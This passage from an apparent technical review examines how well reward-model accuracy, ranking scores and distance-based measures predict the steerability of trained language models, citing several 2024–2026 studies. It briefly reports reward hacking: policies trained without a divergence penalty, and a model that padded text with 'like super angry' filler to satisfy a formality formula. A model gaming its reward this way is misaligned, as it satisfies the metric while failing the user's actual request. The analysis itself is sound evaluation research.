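If the reward model wrongly scores the passable notice at −1, only the excellent one is above average, and the policy moves directly towards it. This error is beneficial, although it lowers the reward model's accuracy. Scoring one of the poor notices at −0.9 instead of −1 is benign, because it remains well below average and loses probability either way. If the common notice is in fact dreadful and the reward model scores it at 0.8, the error is harmful, because the policy can stall on that notice even though the reward model correctly ranks the excellent one higher.

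The proofs cover a single prompt and a simplified policy. The delay can disappear when the passable and excellent responses have similar internal features, because learning one then helps with learning the other. Two formal versions of the same notice might well have similar features.

Shang and colleagues then modified accuracy so that it ignores errors that are unlikely to do harm. *Harm-aware accuracy* also counts a success when every rejected response scores below the average of responses sampled from the policy. If that average is 2, a reward model that scores the rejected response 1.5 and the chosen one 1 makes no error, because neither response would become more likely. If the average is 1.2, the same scores count as an error. Another variant gives more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write.

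This rule can be too lenient. If the chosen response is the best one available and the reward model scores it below average, the policy learns to avoid it, but harm-aware accuracy still counts this as a success. This could happen with a rare but correct response to an unusual request.

To compare the measures, the team trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but weighting by probability did not consistently help. The rank correlations for all the variants stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The team calculated these correlations using examples from the prompts on which it trained the language models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive.

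The same theory applies to rewards that a program calculates from a user's constraints. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints each, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave one point only if it met both. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where half points taught both constraints and the stricter reward failed. A reward that measures each part of a request correctly can therefore produce a policy that follows only part of it.

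### Pairs based on one person's criteria

Accuracy on general benchmarks may be a poor predictor of how well a trained model handles personal requests, because the benchmarks' pairs test general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 response pairs, built from questions that each came with a list of criteria describing the asker's needs. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair, following the criteria in the chosen one and avoiding them in the rejected one. Human annotators rated how well the responses met the criteria on a scale of 1 to 5, and chosen responses averaged at least 4.84, while rejected ones averaged at most 1.49. General quality was high for both but not equal. Helpfulness, for example, averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for chosen responses and 4.30 to 4.55 for rejected ones.

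The highest accuracy of any reward model in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. By default, the reward models received neither the person's history nor the criteria, so they could succeed only where those criteria overlapped with what people generally like, or where the chosen response was simply better. Gemini-3-Flash reached 98% to 99% when given the criteria.

Ma and colleagues used six of the reward models to select the best of 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and to train it with PPO. A larger model then judged the resulting responses against each person's criteria. The table gives rank correlations between the reward models' accuracy on each benchmark and these judgements. The other two benchmarks consist of existing human comparisons, filtered for questions on which people's preferences differ.

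| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark did better than the others, but its correlations are low, and six reward models are too few to establish much. Random rankings of six models would produce a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are statistically robust because each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs. This makes each accuracy estimate fairly precise, but it doesn't show that the correlation would hold for other reward models.

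Much of the weakness in the correlations comes from one model, InternLM2-1.8B. It had the lowest average accuracy of the six, about 54%, but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. The PPO runs also had no penalty for diverging from the reference model, and two of the six policies performed worse than the untrained one, so reward hacking may have influenced the ranking.

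### Why the correlations differ

The reported correlations range from strongly positive to strongly negative, but they come from quite different tests.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three low-scoring ones |
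| Razin and colleagues | RLOO | 6 | −0.28 on the policy's responses |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 13 for each policy | Below 0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 |

The method explains part of the difference, since policy gradient depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. But Ma and colleagues found a low correlation even for best-of-16, which uses only the order. Their benchmark pairs contain polished text from Gemini-3-Flash, while their policy has half a billion parameters, so a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark may poorly predict how well it ranks the policy's outputs.

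Mismatched prompts cause a similar problem. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, reward models trained only on other prompts produced policies one to four points worse than those from the nine matched reward models. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking.

The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance also depends on the range of reward models tested. Including very bad ones can easily produce a high correlation, because almost any measure separates them from the rest. Developers usually choose among reasonably good reward models, and the evidence that accuracy predicts performance within that group is much weaker, at least for policy gradient.

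A developer can improve the test by measuring accuracy and reward variance on responses from the policy that is about to be trained. This takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, since sampling and scoring a few responses per prompt is enough to estimate the variance. But Shang and colleagues found low correlations even on the policies' training prompts, which suggests that a developer choosing between two decent reward models should still train a policy with each and compare what the policies write.

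## Steerability measured as distance from the request

Chang and colleagues evaluate a trained policy's responses by measuring the distance between the requested attributes and the ones produced. This does not require a second response for comparison.

### Texts as points

The test consists of requests to rewrite a text. A program measures four attributes of every text, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

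| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen–Dewaele score, based on the mix of parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average length of a stretch of text before repeated words become too common | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

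To set the scales, the team measured 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book excerpts and television recaps. They rescaled the middle 95% of values on each attribute to run from 0 to 1, and set anything lower to 0 and anything higher to 1. A text's scores on the four attributes give its position in what the team calls *goal-space*.

The Flesch–Kincaid grade is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

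The librarian's original notice, with 11 words and 17 syllables in one sentence, has a grade of 6.9. The casual notice B also comes out at 6.9, but the formal notice A has 19 words and 28 syllables and a grade of 9.2. Making the notice more formal therefore also made it harder to read by more than two school grades, or about 0.22 on the scale, which the librarian had not requested. (The notices are too short for the test itself. Its texts have at least 50 words, because the diversity measure is unreliable below that.)

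The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. It is based on the observation that informal language depends more on context. For example, "She said so yesterday" makes sense only to someone who knows who she is and what she said.

Chang and colleagues chose fixed formulas so that measurement errors would not be mistaken for errors by the model being tested. But the formulas capture only part of what people mean by terms such as "reading difficulty" and "formality". When the team asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which of two versions was longer, harder to read and so on, its answers agreed with the formulas 84% of the time for length, 73% for reading difficulty and formality, and 67% for diversity. Guessing would give 50%. A trained classifier could replace a formula,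 but its errors would then affect the measurement.

### Steering error and its two parts

Each request involves three points: the source text z₀, the target z* and the model's output ẑ. The target has the same value as the source on every attribute that the user did not ask to change. Steering error is the ordinary straight-line distance between target and output:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖.

Two further scores separate the ways of missing the target. The team splits the gap z* − ẑ into a part along the line from source to target and a part at right angles to it, and then takes the length of each:

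miscalibration = (length of the part along the line) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (length of the part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

Miscalibration is relative to the change the user requested, and orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is relative to the change the model made.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and a user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 without making it more formal. The target is (0.7, 0.3). The table gives scores for four possible outputs.

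| Output | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little too easy | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Much too hard | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right difficulty, too formal | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Unchanged copy | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.4 | 1 | 0/0 |

The last two outputs have the same steering error but different miscalibration scores. One makes exactly the requested change and an equally large unrequested one, while the other makes no change.

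Orthogonality is undefined for an unchanged copy of the text, because the formula divides by the distance moved, which is zero. Chang and colleagues describe copying as a trivial way to minimise orthogonality, so they evidently count it as zero. A model that returned every text unchanged would therefore get the best possible score for side effects.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so it ignores the size of the change. An output at (0.3, 0.32), where formality rose by a barely noticeable 0.02 and nothing else changed, has an orthogonality of 1, the worst possible value. The score also doesn't distinguish a change in the requested direction from one in the opposite direction. A text made easier instead of harder, at (0.1, 0.3), has an orthogonality of 0 but a steering error of 0.6. Orthogonality is therefore hard to interpret without the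 other two scores.

Steering error depends on the choice of scales. The distance treats a difference of 0.1 on one attribute as equal to 0.1 on any other, so one school grade of reading difficulty counts as much as 143 words of length. These equivalences come from how much the 8,303 texts varied, and a user with a strict word limit would choose different ones.

None of the four attributes measures what the text says, either. Changing the day in a notice from "return on Tuesday" to "return on Wednesday" would leave its position unchanged. Chang and colleagues did remove refusals and unrelated rewrites, using a language model to flag cases and then checking them by hand, but the filter tested only whether the two texts broadly covered the same topic or events.

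### Sampling requests evenly

The main test, which the team calls a *steerability probe*, pairs each of 64 source texts with 32 requests, for a total of 2,048 requests. For each request, the team picked three of the four attributes at random and moved each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, shortening the range where a text was already near one end of the scale. Rare combinations, such as shorter but more formal, are therefore as likely as common ones.

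Real texts also cluster in some parts of goal-space. To even out the sample, the team trained a classifier to distinguish the positions of real texts from random positions, then sampled texts more often where the classifier showed they were rare.

Without this reweighting, the scores were only slightly worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that the failures are unlikely to be concentrated in one overrepresented kind of goal. But the comparison changed only the source texts. The requested changes were evenly spread in both versions, so the comparison does not show how the models would score on the requests people usually make.

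Unlike a user survey, sampling requests evenly shows how well a model covers the space of possible requests. To estimate how many users will be satisfied, a developer has to weight the requests by demand. The team searched public chat logs and found real requests to change each of the four attributes, but "repetitive" was the only search term that found any for lexical diversity.

A template converted each target into words. It used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no modifier in between, as in "make it slightly longer, much more formal and easier to read". Because these prompts don't specify the exact target, the team grouped targets and outputs into the same bands before calculating the reported scores. In the earlier example, the target requires a change of 0.4 and the first output changes by 0.3. Both fall in the middle band, so the reported error would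 presumably be zero instead of 0.1.

The bands do not solve the problem for length. On a scale where 0.1 is 143 words, a request to make a 100-word text "slightly longer" has a target of about 243 to 386 words. Few people would call that slight, and a model that added 30 words would seem to fall short. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some miscalibration is expected because a model may interpret "slightly" and "much" differently from the template.

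### What the models changed

The team tested models from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, along with o1-mini and o3-mini. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results describe that generation.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and the best model, GPT-4.1, had 0.429. Picking a random level for each attribute gave 0.770, but this baseline is easy to beat. Under the sampling rule, a model that copied every text would have an error of roughly 0.7 before any grouping into bands. Llama-3.3-70B therefore covered only part of the distance to the typical target.

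Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion one. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model at 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between what the user requested and what the model did. This is better than aimless change, since a movement in a random direction through four dimensions would have a median orthogonality of about 0.92. (In two dimensions it would be 0.71, so scores from tests with different numbers of attributes are not comparable.)

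When users asked Llama-3.3-70B for text that was harder to read and did not mention formality, it usually raised formality as a side effect, as in notice A. The two attributes often go together in ordinary writing, although a writer can separate them, for example with long words in short sentences. The median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move both in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the comparison showed the same tendency.

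This is the paper's strongest evidence that the models have a steering problem and that the scores do not merely reflect vague prompts. Both groups of requests used the same template and formulas, so any odd scaling of "slightly" should affect them about equally.

Better prompts helped little. The prompts in the main test already included an instruction not to change anything else about the text, even if the result sounded unnatural. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing this instruction and adding specific editing advice reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality was somewhat lower with the instruction, but still close to 1. The instruction seems to have made the model edit less overall, without making it much better at changing only what was requested.

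The team also let Llama-3.1-8B write several responses and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, its median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one. The small model could therefore write good responses, but its first attempt was rarely one of them. Each further doubling of attempts lowered the median by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts would leave it at about 0.25 or above. Choosing the best response also required the exact target, which a user who types "slightly more formal" does not supply.

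### Training on the distance

If good responses exist but are rare, training might make them common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the steering error as the reward. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. The table gives mean scores on 1,024 requests about texts not seen in training.

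| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full distance cut the mean error by 60% and beat the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Nearly all of the gain came from lower miscalibration. The untrained model's miscalibration was 0.986, about what a model would get by copying every text. It returned 135 of the 1,024 texts word for word, but stopped copying after training.

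Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.121, but its table lists that as the best-of-128 score.) The untrained model's score was misleadingly good because copies have no side effects. The trained model made far larger changes with about the same proportion of side effects. That is an improvement in a sense, but training did not remove the side effects.

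The last two rows support using the full distance rather than either of its parts. The model rewarded only for low orthogonality almost eliminated side effects but missed the requested change by more than it had before training. The model rewarded only for low miscalibration more than doubled its side effects and, surprisingly, also had worse miscalibration than the model trained on the full distance. The team suggests that a reward gives the model too little guidance when it ignores one attribute.

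The team then tested requests to change both attributes at once, which had not appeared in training. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.216 for changes in the same direction and 0.330 for changes in opposite directions. Afterwards the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues took the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because the score for same-direction requests, the easier kind, got worse. That score may have risen partly because the model stopped copying, so it is hard to tell from this result whether the model learned independent control.

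When asked to make a news story about a television talent show much more informal, the trained model filled it with phrases such as "totally getting roasted" and "like super angry". Adverbs rose from 4.3% of the words to 14.2%, and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. The model had learned to satisfy the formality formula, which gives a lower score to text with more of these words. The filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the new version three grades harder, so the measured side effect on difficulty may not be real.

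### A pairwise term with a measured margin

During training, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the team kept the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest for a policy-gradient update.

To this the team added a pairwise term based on IPO, but with a target margin that depends on how much better one response is than the other:

( h − (r₁ − r₂)/τ )².

As in IPO, h is the pair's shift in relative log-probability, in nats. The rewards r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' steering errors with a minus sign, and τ sets the scale. (The published formula adds this square to a quantity that training maximises, which would push margins away from their targets. It makes sense only as a penalty, so the plus sign is probably a slip.)

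The team set τ to 1. In the worked example, the slightly too easy response has an error of 0.1 and the overly formal one has an error of 0.4, so their target margin is 0.3 nats. The much too hard response has an error of 0.3, so it should gain only 0.1 nats on the overly formal one. The overly formal response and the copy are equally far from the target, so training should leave their relative probability unchanged.

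This is the same idea as Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal version of DPO, with a measured distance in place of a labeller's stated price. A program scores both responses against the request, so each pair records how much closer one response is than the other. The derivation assumes that people would prefer whichever response is closer to the target, averaged over different wordings of the same request.

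Chang and colleagues use a pairwise comparison to train the model but would not evaluate it by ranking. How much the pairwise term contributed to the improvement is unclear, because the published comparisons vary the reward but not this term. The policy-gradient update alone might have produced most of the improvement.

### What users can reach

Vafa and colleagues also define steerability through a distance, but in their setup a person writes the prompts. They divide the shortfall between the best imaginable output and the user's result into two gaps. The *producibility gap* is the distance between the best imaginable output and the best one the model can produce. The *steerability gap* is the distance between the model's best output and the user's result. If the best imaginable output scores 1, the model's best scores 0.95, and the user's result scores 0.7, the producibility gap is 0.05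 and the steerability gap is 0.25.

Chang and colleagues' steering error includes both gaps. Chang and colleagues avoid requests to push extreme texts further, but a given model might still be unable to produce a particular combination of length, difficulty, diversity and formality. Their best-of-128 test partly addresses this by showing that much better responses were available. Vafa and colleagues' test avoids the first gap because its targets are the model's own outputs.

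When people steer a model, much of their apparent success may come from trying several times. In the image experiment described earlier, a user's best attempt was on average 23% more similar to the target than their first. Vafa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of attempts as the users, this blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts, 87%.

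They ran a smaller study with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw a news headline and a restyled version of it, and tried to get the model to produce the restyled version without using its new words in their prompts. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and last attempts were not reliably closer to the target than first ones. Banning the new words stops participants from dictating the answer, but makes the task harder than most real editing, where users can type the exact phrase they want.

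The headline study accounts for users' difficulty in putting a goal into words and allows several rounds of correction. The probe gives the model a single template prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a user who replied "less formal, please" would get what they wanted. But it can test thousands of requests cheaply and show which attribute went wrong.

### How far a prompt can move a model

A third definition measures how far a prompt can move a model from its usual behaviour, without setting a target. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) use it in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They give the model one or more principles to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and then ask whether it would say various other statements. They use the yes-or-no answers to estimate how strongly the model expresses each of 32 traits and views, with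 and without the principles.

Their index compares probability distributions, but single numbers can show how it works. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for agreeableness by default, on a scale from 0 to 1. If principles in favour of agreeableness raise this to 0.9, the index is 0.1 in the positive direction. If the opposite principles lower it to 0.3, the index is 0.5 in the negative direction.

With a single principle, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's index averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative, and the other five models also tended to move further in the negative direction. Some of this asymmetry comes from where the models start. A model that begins at 0.8 can gain at most 0.2, because the index divides by the whole range rather than the remaining range. Miehling and colleagues intend the starting point to count, because a skewed default limits which users a model can represent.

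More movement always improves the index, so it cannot detect a model that goes too far. If a user wants a slightly more agreeable assistant and gets a fawning one, the model still scores as highly steerable. The index also misses side effects, because each statement in the data is labelled for only one trait. In the example with reading difficulty and formality, an index of this kind would give the highest score to the text that was much too hard, and the same score to a perfect rewrite and the one that was too formal.

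More recent papers still define steerability differently. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the word to mean whether adjusting a model's internal activations has the intended effect. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) is closer to the subject of this section. It tests control over language features and personality at several levels of detail, and finds that models do worse as the request becomes more specific. But it tests one concept at a time and relies on language models as judges, so it cannot show whether newer models still make text more formal when a user only wants it harder to read.

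## Whether a ranking score can measure steerability

Steering error measures how far one output lies from one request, while a ranking score only puts two outputs in order. Chang and colleagues compare these approaches in a table of four *scoring functions*, each of which turns an output into a number. In the table, z* is the target, ẑ is the output's position, and 1[…] equals one if the bracketed statement is true and zero otherwise.

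| Score | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1[ẑ = z*] | Tests of instruction following or mathematics |
| Ranking accuracy | 1[R(ẑ₁) > R(ẑ₂)], where R is a reward | Datasets of preference pairs or rankings |
| One-dimensional score | z* − ẑ, for one attribute | Questionnaires about a model's behaviour |
| Steering error | ‖z* − ẑ‖, for several attributes | Requests sampled evenly from goal-space |

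In the earlier example, a text scored 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and a user wanted to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The next table applies each function to the same four outputs. For the ranking, R is the negative of the steering error, and each output is compared with an unchanged copy of the text.

| Output | Correctness | Beats the copy | Difficulty only | Steering error |
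|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little too easy | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Much too hard | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right difficulty, too formal | 0 | 0 (tie) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unchanged copy | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Correctness does not distinguish between any of the outputs. The text that became far too formal gets a perfect one-dimensional score. That score, as written, is also signed, so one text that is 0.3 too hard and another that is 0.3 too easy would average to zero, which counts as perfect. The ranking gives the first two outputs the same score, although one is three times as far from the target as the other. Chang and colleagues object to rankings because they can give the same score to responses that miss the request in different ways.

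The ranking formula also contains no target, so it reflects the request only if R does. The score shows which output people would tend to like if R is a general-purpose reward model, and which output came closer to the request if R is steering error. So only some rankings ignore the request, but all of them lose the size of the error. Evaluators pair rankings with existing preference data only out of habit, and could just as well rank outputs on evenly sampled requests.

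### Loss and accuracy on held-out pairs

Neither the InstructGPT paper nor the DPO paper proposed its training loss as a measure of steerability. An evaluator could use ranking for that purpose in three ways, which have different weaknesses: reporting the loss on held-out pairs, reporting the accuracy on those pairs, or giving two systems the same request and recording which came closer to fulfilling it.

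The held-out DPO loss measures a policy's change from its reference model. A policy identical to its reference has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, even if it already meets every request exactly. A policy that started badly and then shifted the log-probability gap on every pair by 10 nats towards the preferred response would have a loss of 0.313 at β = 0.1, and its outputs could still be far from what users want. Computing the same policy's loss with β = 0.5 would give 0.007, although its outputs would be unchanged. In RLHF, the loss measures the reward model rather than the policy.

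Accuracy on held-out pairs does not depend on β if the evaluator uses the policy's own probabilities. But the policy may almost never write either response in a pair. Suppose the chosen response has a steering error of 0.05 and the rejected one has an error of 0.40. One policy writes the chosen response 2% of the time, the rejected one 1% of the time, and otherwise writes texts with an error of 0.5. It ranks the pair correctly, and its mean error is 0.49. Another policy writes the chosen response 45% of the time and the rejected one 55% of the time. It ranks the pair wrongly, but its mean error is 0.24, about half the first policy's.

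Judging each pair strictly by the user's request would not fix this, because the test would still cover text that the policy may never write.

### Which system came closer

Comparing the systems' own outputs avoids that problem, because the test then covers text that users would see. Suppose a program measures the steering error of each output, and the system with the smaller error wins the request. The table gives three possible results for systems X and Y.

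| Case | X's error | Y's error | X's win rate | X's mean error minus Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both far from the target | 0.35 | 0.40 | 100% | −0.05 |
| Both close to the target | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100% | −0.05 |
| Narrow wins, heavy losses | 0.19 on 90% of requests, 0.70 on 10% | 0.20 | 90% | +0.041 |

X always wins in the first two cases, but it comes close to doing what users ask only in the second. A win rate of 100% therefore cannot establish that a system is steerable. In the third case, X wins nine requests out of ten by 0.01 and loses the tenth by 0.5, so its average error is 0.041 larger than Y's. Anyone choosing by win rate would pick the system that is worse on average. The win rate does correctly measure how likely X is to come closer than Y on a random request.

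Win rates may not put three systems in a consistent order. Suppose X has errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three requests, Y has errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and Z has errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. X beats Y on two requests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. All three have a mean error of 0.2, which correctly shows no overall difference.

A ranking also treats errors of equal size as ties, even when they have different causes. In the example above, an output at (1.0, 0.3) overshoots the requested difficulty by 0.3, while an output at (0.7, 0.6) has the right difficulty but an unwanted rise of 0.3 in formality. Steering error has the same limitation, since it is 0.3 for both outputs. Distinguishing them requires separate scores for miscalibration and side effects, and an evaluator could also rank systems on each of those scores.

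A ranking does preserve the order of the outputs. In deriving their pairwise training term, Chang and colleagues assume that the response people choose more often over a pool of alternatives is closer to the target, and that responses people choose equally often are equally far from it. If so, comparisons are enough for a developer who only wants to find the closest of several outputs, such as the best of 128 attempts.

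The assumption also implies that a response's distance from the target is a decreasing function of its share of wins, but the comparisons do not determine that function. Suppose judges make no mistakes. A response that beats 90% of the pool is 0.1 from the target if the pool's distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 0.32 from it if they are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem because their program measures the distances directly.

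The second half of the example suggests a remedy, though. An evaluator who knows the opponents' errors can estimate the response's error. If the response beats a text with an error of 0.2 but loses to one with an error of 0.1, its error must be between the two.

### Building a scale from comparisons

This remedy could help only with goals that no formula can measure, but there are many of these. Chang and colleagues leave goals such as style to future work. If the librarian asks for a warmer notice, someone has to judge how warm the result is, and judges may compare two texts more reliably than they can score either one. A ranking could then be more accurate than a direct score, even though each comparison gives less information.

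*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on human values such as benevolence, security and justice. Several language models rated how strongly texts support or oppose a value, from −10 to 10, and the paper compares these ratings with scores calculated from rankings. The human labels in the table come from ValueNet, an existing dataset.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
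| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Scores that changed sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Part of the fall in variance may come from the shared scale. Some models use extreme ratings and others stay near the middle, so their ratings can differ even when they agree on the order. Rescaling each model's ratings might have removed some of that difference. Rescaling would not affect agreement on the order of two texts, so the rise in agreement from 77.4% to 84.2% is better evidence that comparison itself helps.

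To build the scale, Kim and colleagues collected up to 10,000 texts for each of 32 values. Five language models compared the texts in pairs, choosing the one that supports the value more, and each text was paired with many randomly chosen others. The team then fitted the Plackett–Luce model described earlier, which for pairs is the same as Bradley–Terry, and rescaled the fitted scores to run from −10 to 10. Finally, seven models checked whether each score was plausible. If at least two rated it implausible, people reviewed the text, and the team averaged their score with the fitted one.

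The result is a database of texts with known positions. For example, reporting a cheater in college scores 4.1 for justice, and rescuing people from concentration camps scores 8.5 for benevolence. These texts serve as *anchors*, fixed points that a judge can use to place a new text.

To score a model's response, Kim and colleagues put it in a *window* with five anchors drawn from different parts of the scale. A judge model ranks the six texts from most supportive to most opposing. The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of such a ranking as a product with one factor for each position:

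P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ e^(uⱼ) / (sum of e^u over the texts in position j and below).

Here uⱼ is the score of the text in position j. The team keeps the anchors' scores from the database fixed and finds the response score that makes the judge's ranking most probable. If the anchors score −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the judge places the response between the anchors at 0 and 4, the best-fitting score is about 2.0. Every response the judge places there gets the same score from this window. Further windows with different anchors narrow the position down, and the team uses three by default, then makes a final adjustment for each value.

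The method cannot measure how far a response lies beyond the anchors. If a response ranks above every anchor in every window, its best-fitting score is infinite, for the same reason that a unanimous preference has no finite margin under Bradley–Terry. Kim and colleagues therefore limit the score to the range of the anchors, so a response far more benevolent than the top anchor gets the same score as one that ranks just above it.

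The rescaling also affects the fit because, in the Plackett–Luce model, the gap between two texts' scores determines how often a judge will reverse their order. The model predicts that judges will reverse texts one point apart 27% of the time. But the team chose the scale from −10 to 10 for convenience, and real judges may reverse such texts more or less often.

### How far to trust the judge

A judge that favours whichever text comes first would distort the scale, so Kim and colleagues randomised the order of pairs and counted how often each model chose each position. Several models markedly preferred one position. Gemma-3-27B came closest to an even split, and the team made it the default judge. This test detects only position bias, and a judge that answered at random would also pass it. When the team used other judges, the ranking scores changed modestly, less than direct ratings did.

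The scores also settle quickly. With windows of six texts, they changed by less than 0.3 points in most cases after the second window. Three such windows gave scores within one point of a reference computed from windows of 30 texts. Scores from comparing two texts at a time settled more slowly for the same number of comparisons. This stability shows that more judgements of the same sort would not change the result, but a judge that consistently misunderstood benevolence would give equally stable scores.

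Comparing the scores with people's judgments gives some protection against that. In a study with 25 evaluators, the database's scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four individual models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. People's choices between two texts matched the order in the database 85.3% of the time. Part of the database's advantage may come from pooling, because it combines five models and some human corrections. The team also used people's direct ratings as the standard of accuracy, so its case against direct rating applies to language models as judges, and not necessarily to people.

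### Placing the request on the scale

An intensity scale measures steerability only if the request also has a position on it. Kim and colleagues define a model as steerable if the intensity of its response is close to what the user specified. They tested ten models with four levels of request, from −2 for "strongly rejects" to +2 for "strongly values". But their main results are gains, calculated as the score of the steered response minus the score of the model's default response.

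A model can get a higher gain by missing the request. If the default response scores 5 for benevolence and a user wants a response that values it slightly, a response that scores 9 has a gain of 4 and one that scores 5 has a gain of zero, even though the second may well be closer to what the user wants. The prompt steerability index of Miehling and colleagues has the same weakness.

The test already has score bands that an evaluator could use as targets, measuring how far a response falls outside them. The bands come from a version in which the prompt contains three example texts and asks the model to infer the user's values from them. For a target of +1 (slight support), the examples have scores between 3 and 7, and for −1 (slight rejection), between −7 and −3. For another test, Kim and colleagues report the scores themselves, so they can be compared directly with the bands, which a table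 of gains would not allow. Requests to reject conformity produced an average score of 4.7, which is inside the band for slight support and at least 7.7 points from either negative band. Requests to reject benevolence produced an average of −3.3, just inside the band for slight rejection.

When a request is made in words, someone still has to decide which scores "slightly" covers, as in Chang and colleagues' templates. Using an example text avoids much of this difficulty. The librarian could point to an old notice and ask for a new one that is just as warm. If judges had already rated the old notice on a scale of warmth, its score would be the target, and the error would be the difference between that score and the new notice's score.

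Requests that involve several attributes are harder to score. Kim and colleagues fit and rescale each value separately, and they warn that scores for different values are not comparable. A three-point change in benevolence may not be as large as a three-point change in security, so combining them into one distance requires weights that cannot be derived from the rankings. Steering error has a similar problem, because its weights depend on how much a particular sample of texts varied.

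Separate scores for each value can still reveal side effects and conflicts. When Kim and colleagues asked models to express five values at once, at levels of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the value set to 2 mostly determined the result. The negative targets usually weakened a value without reversing it. When they asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, conformity fell sharply, while hedonism fell less or rose slightly. A win rate against another model would not have separated these effects.

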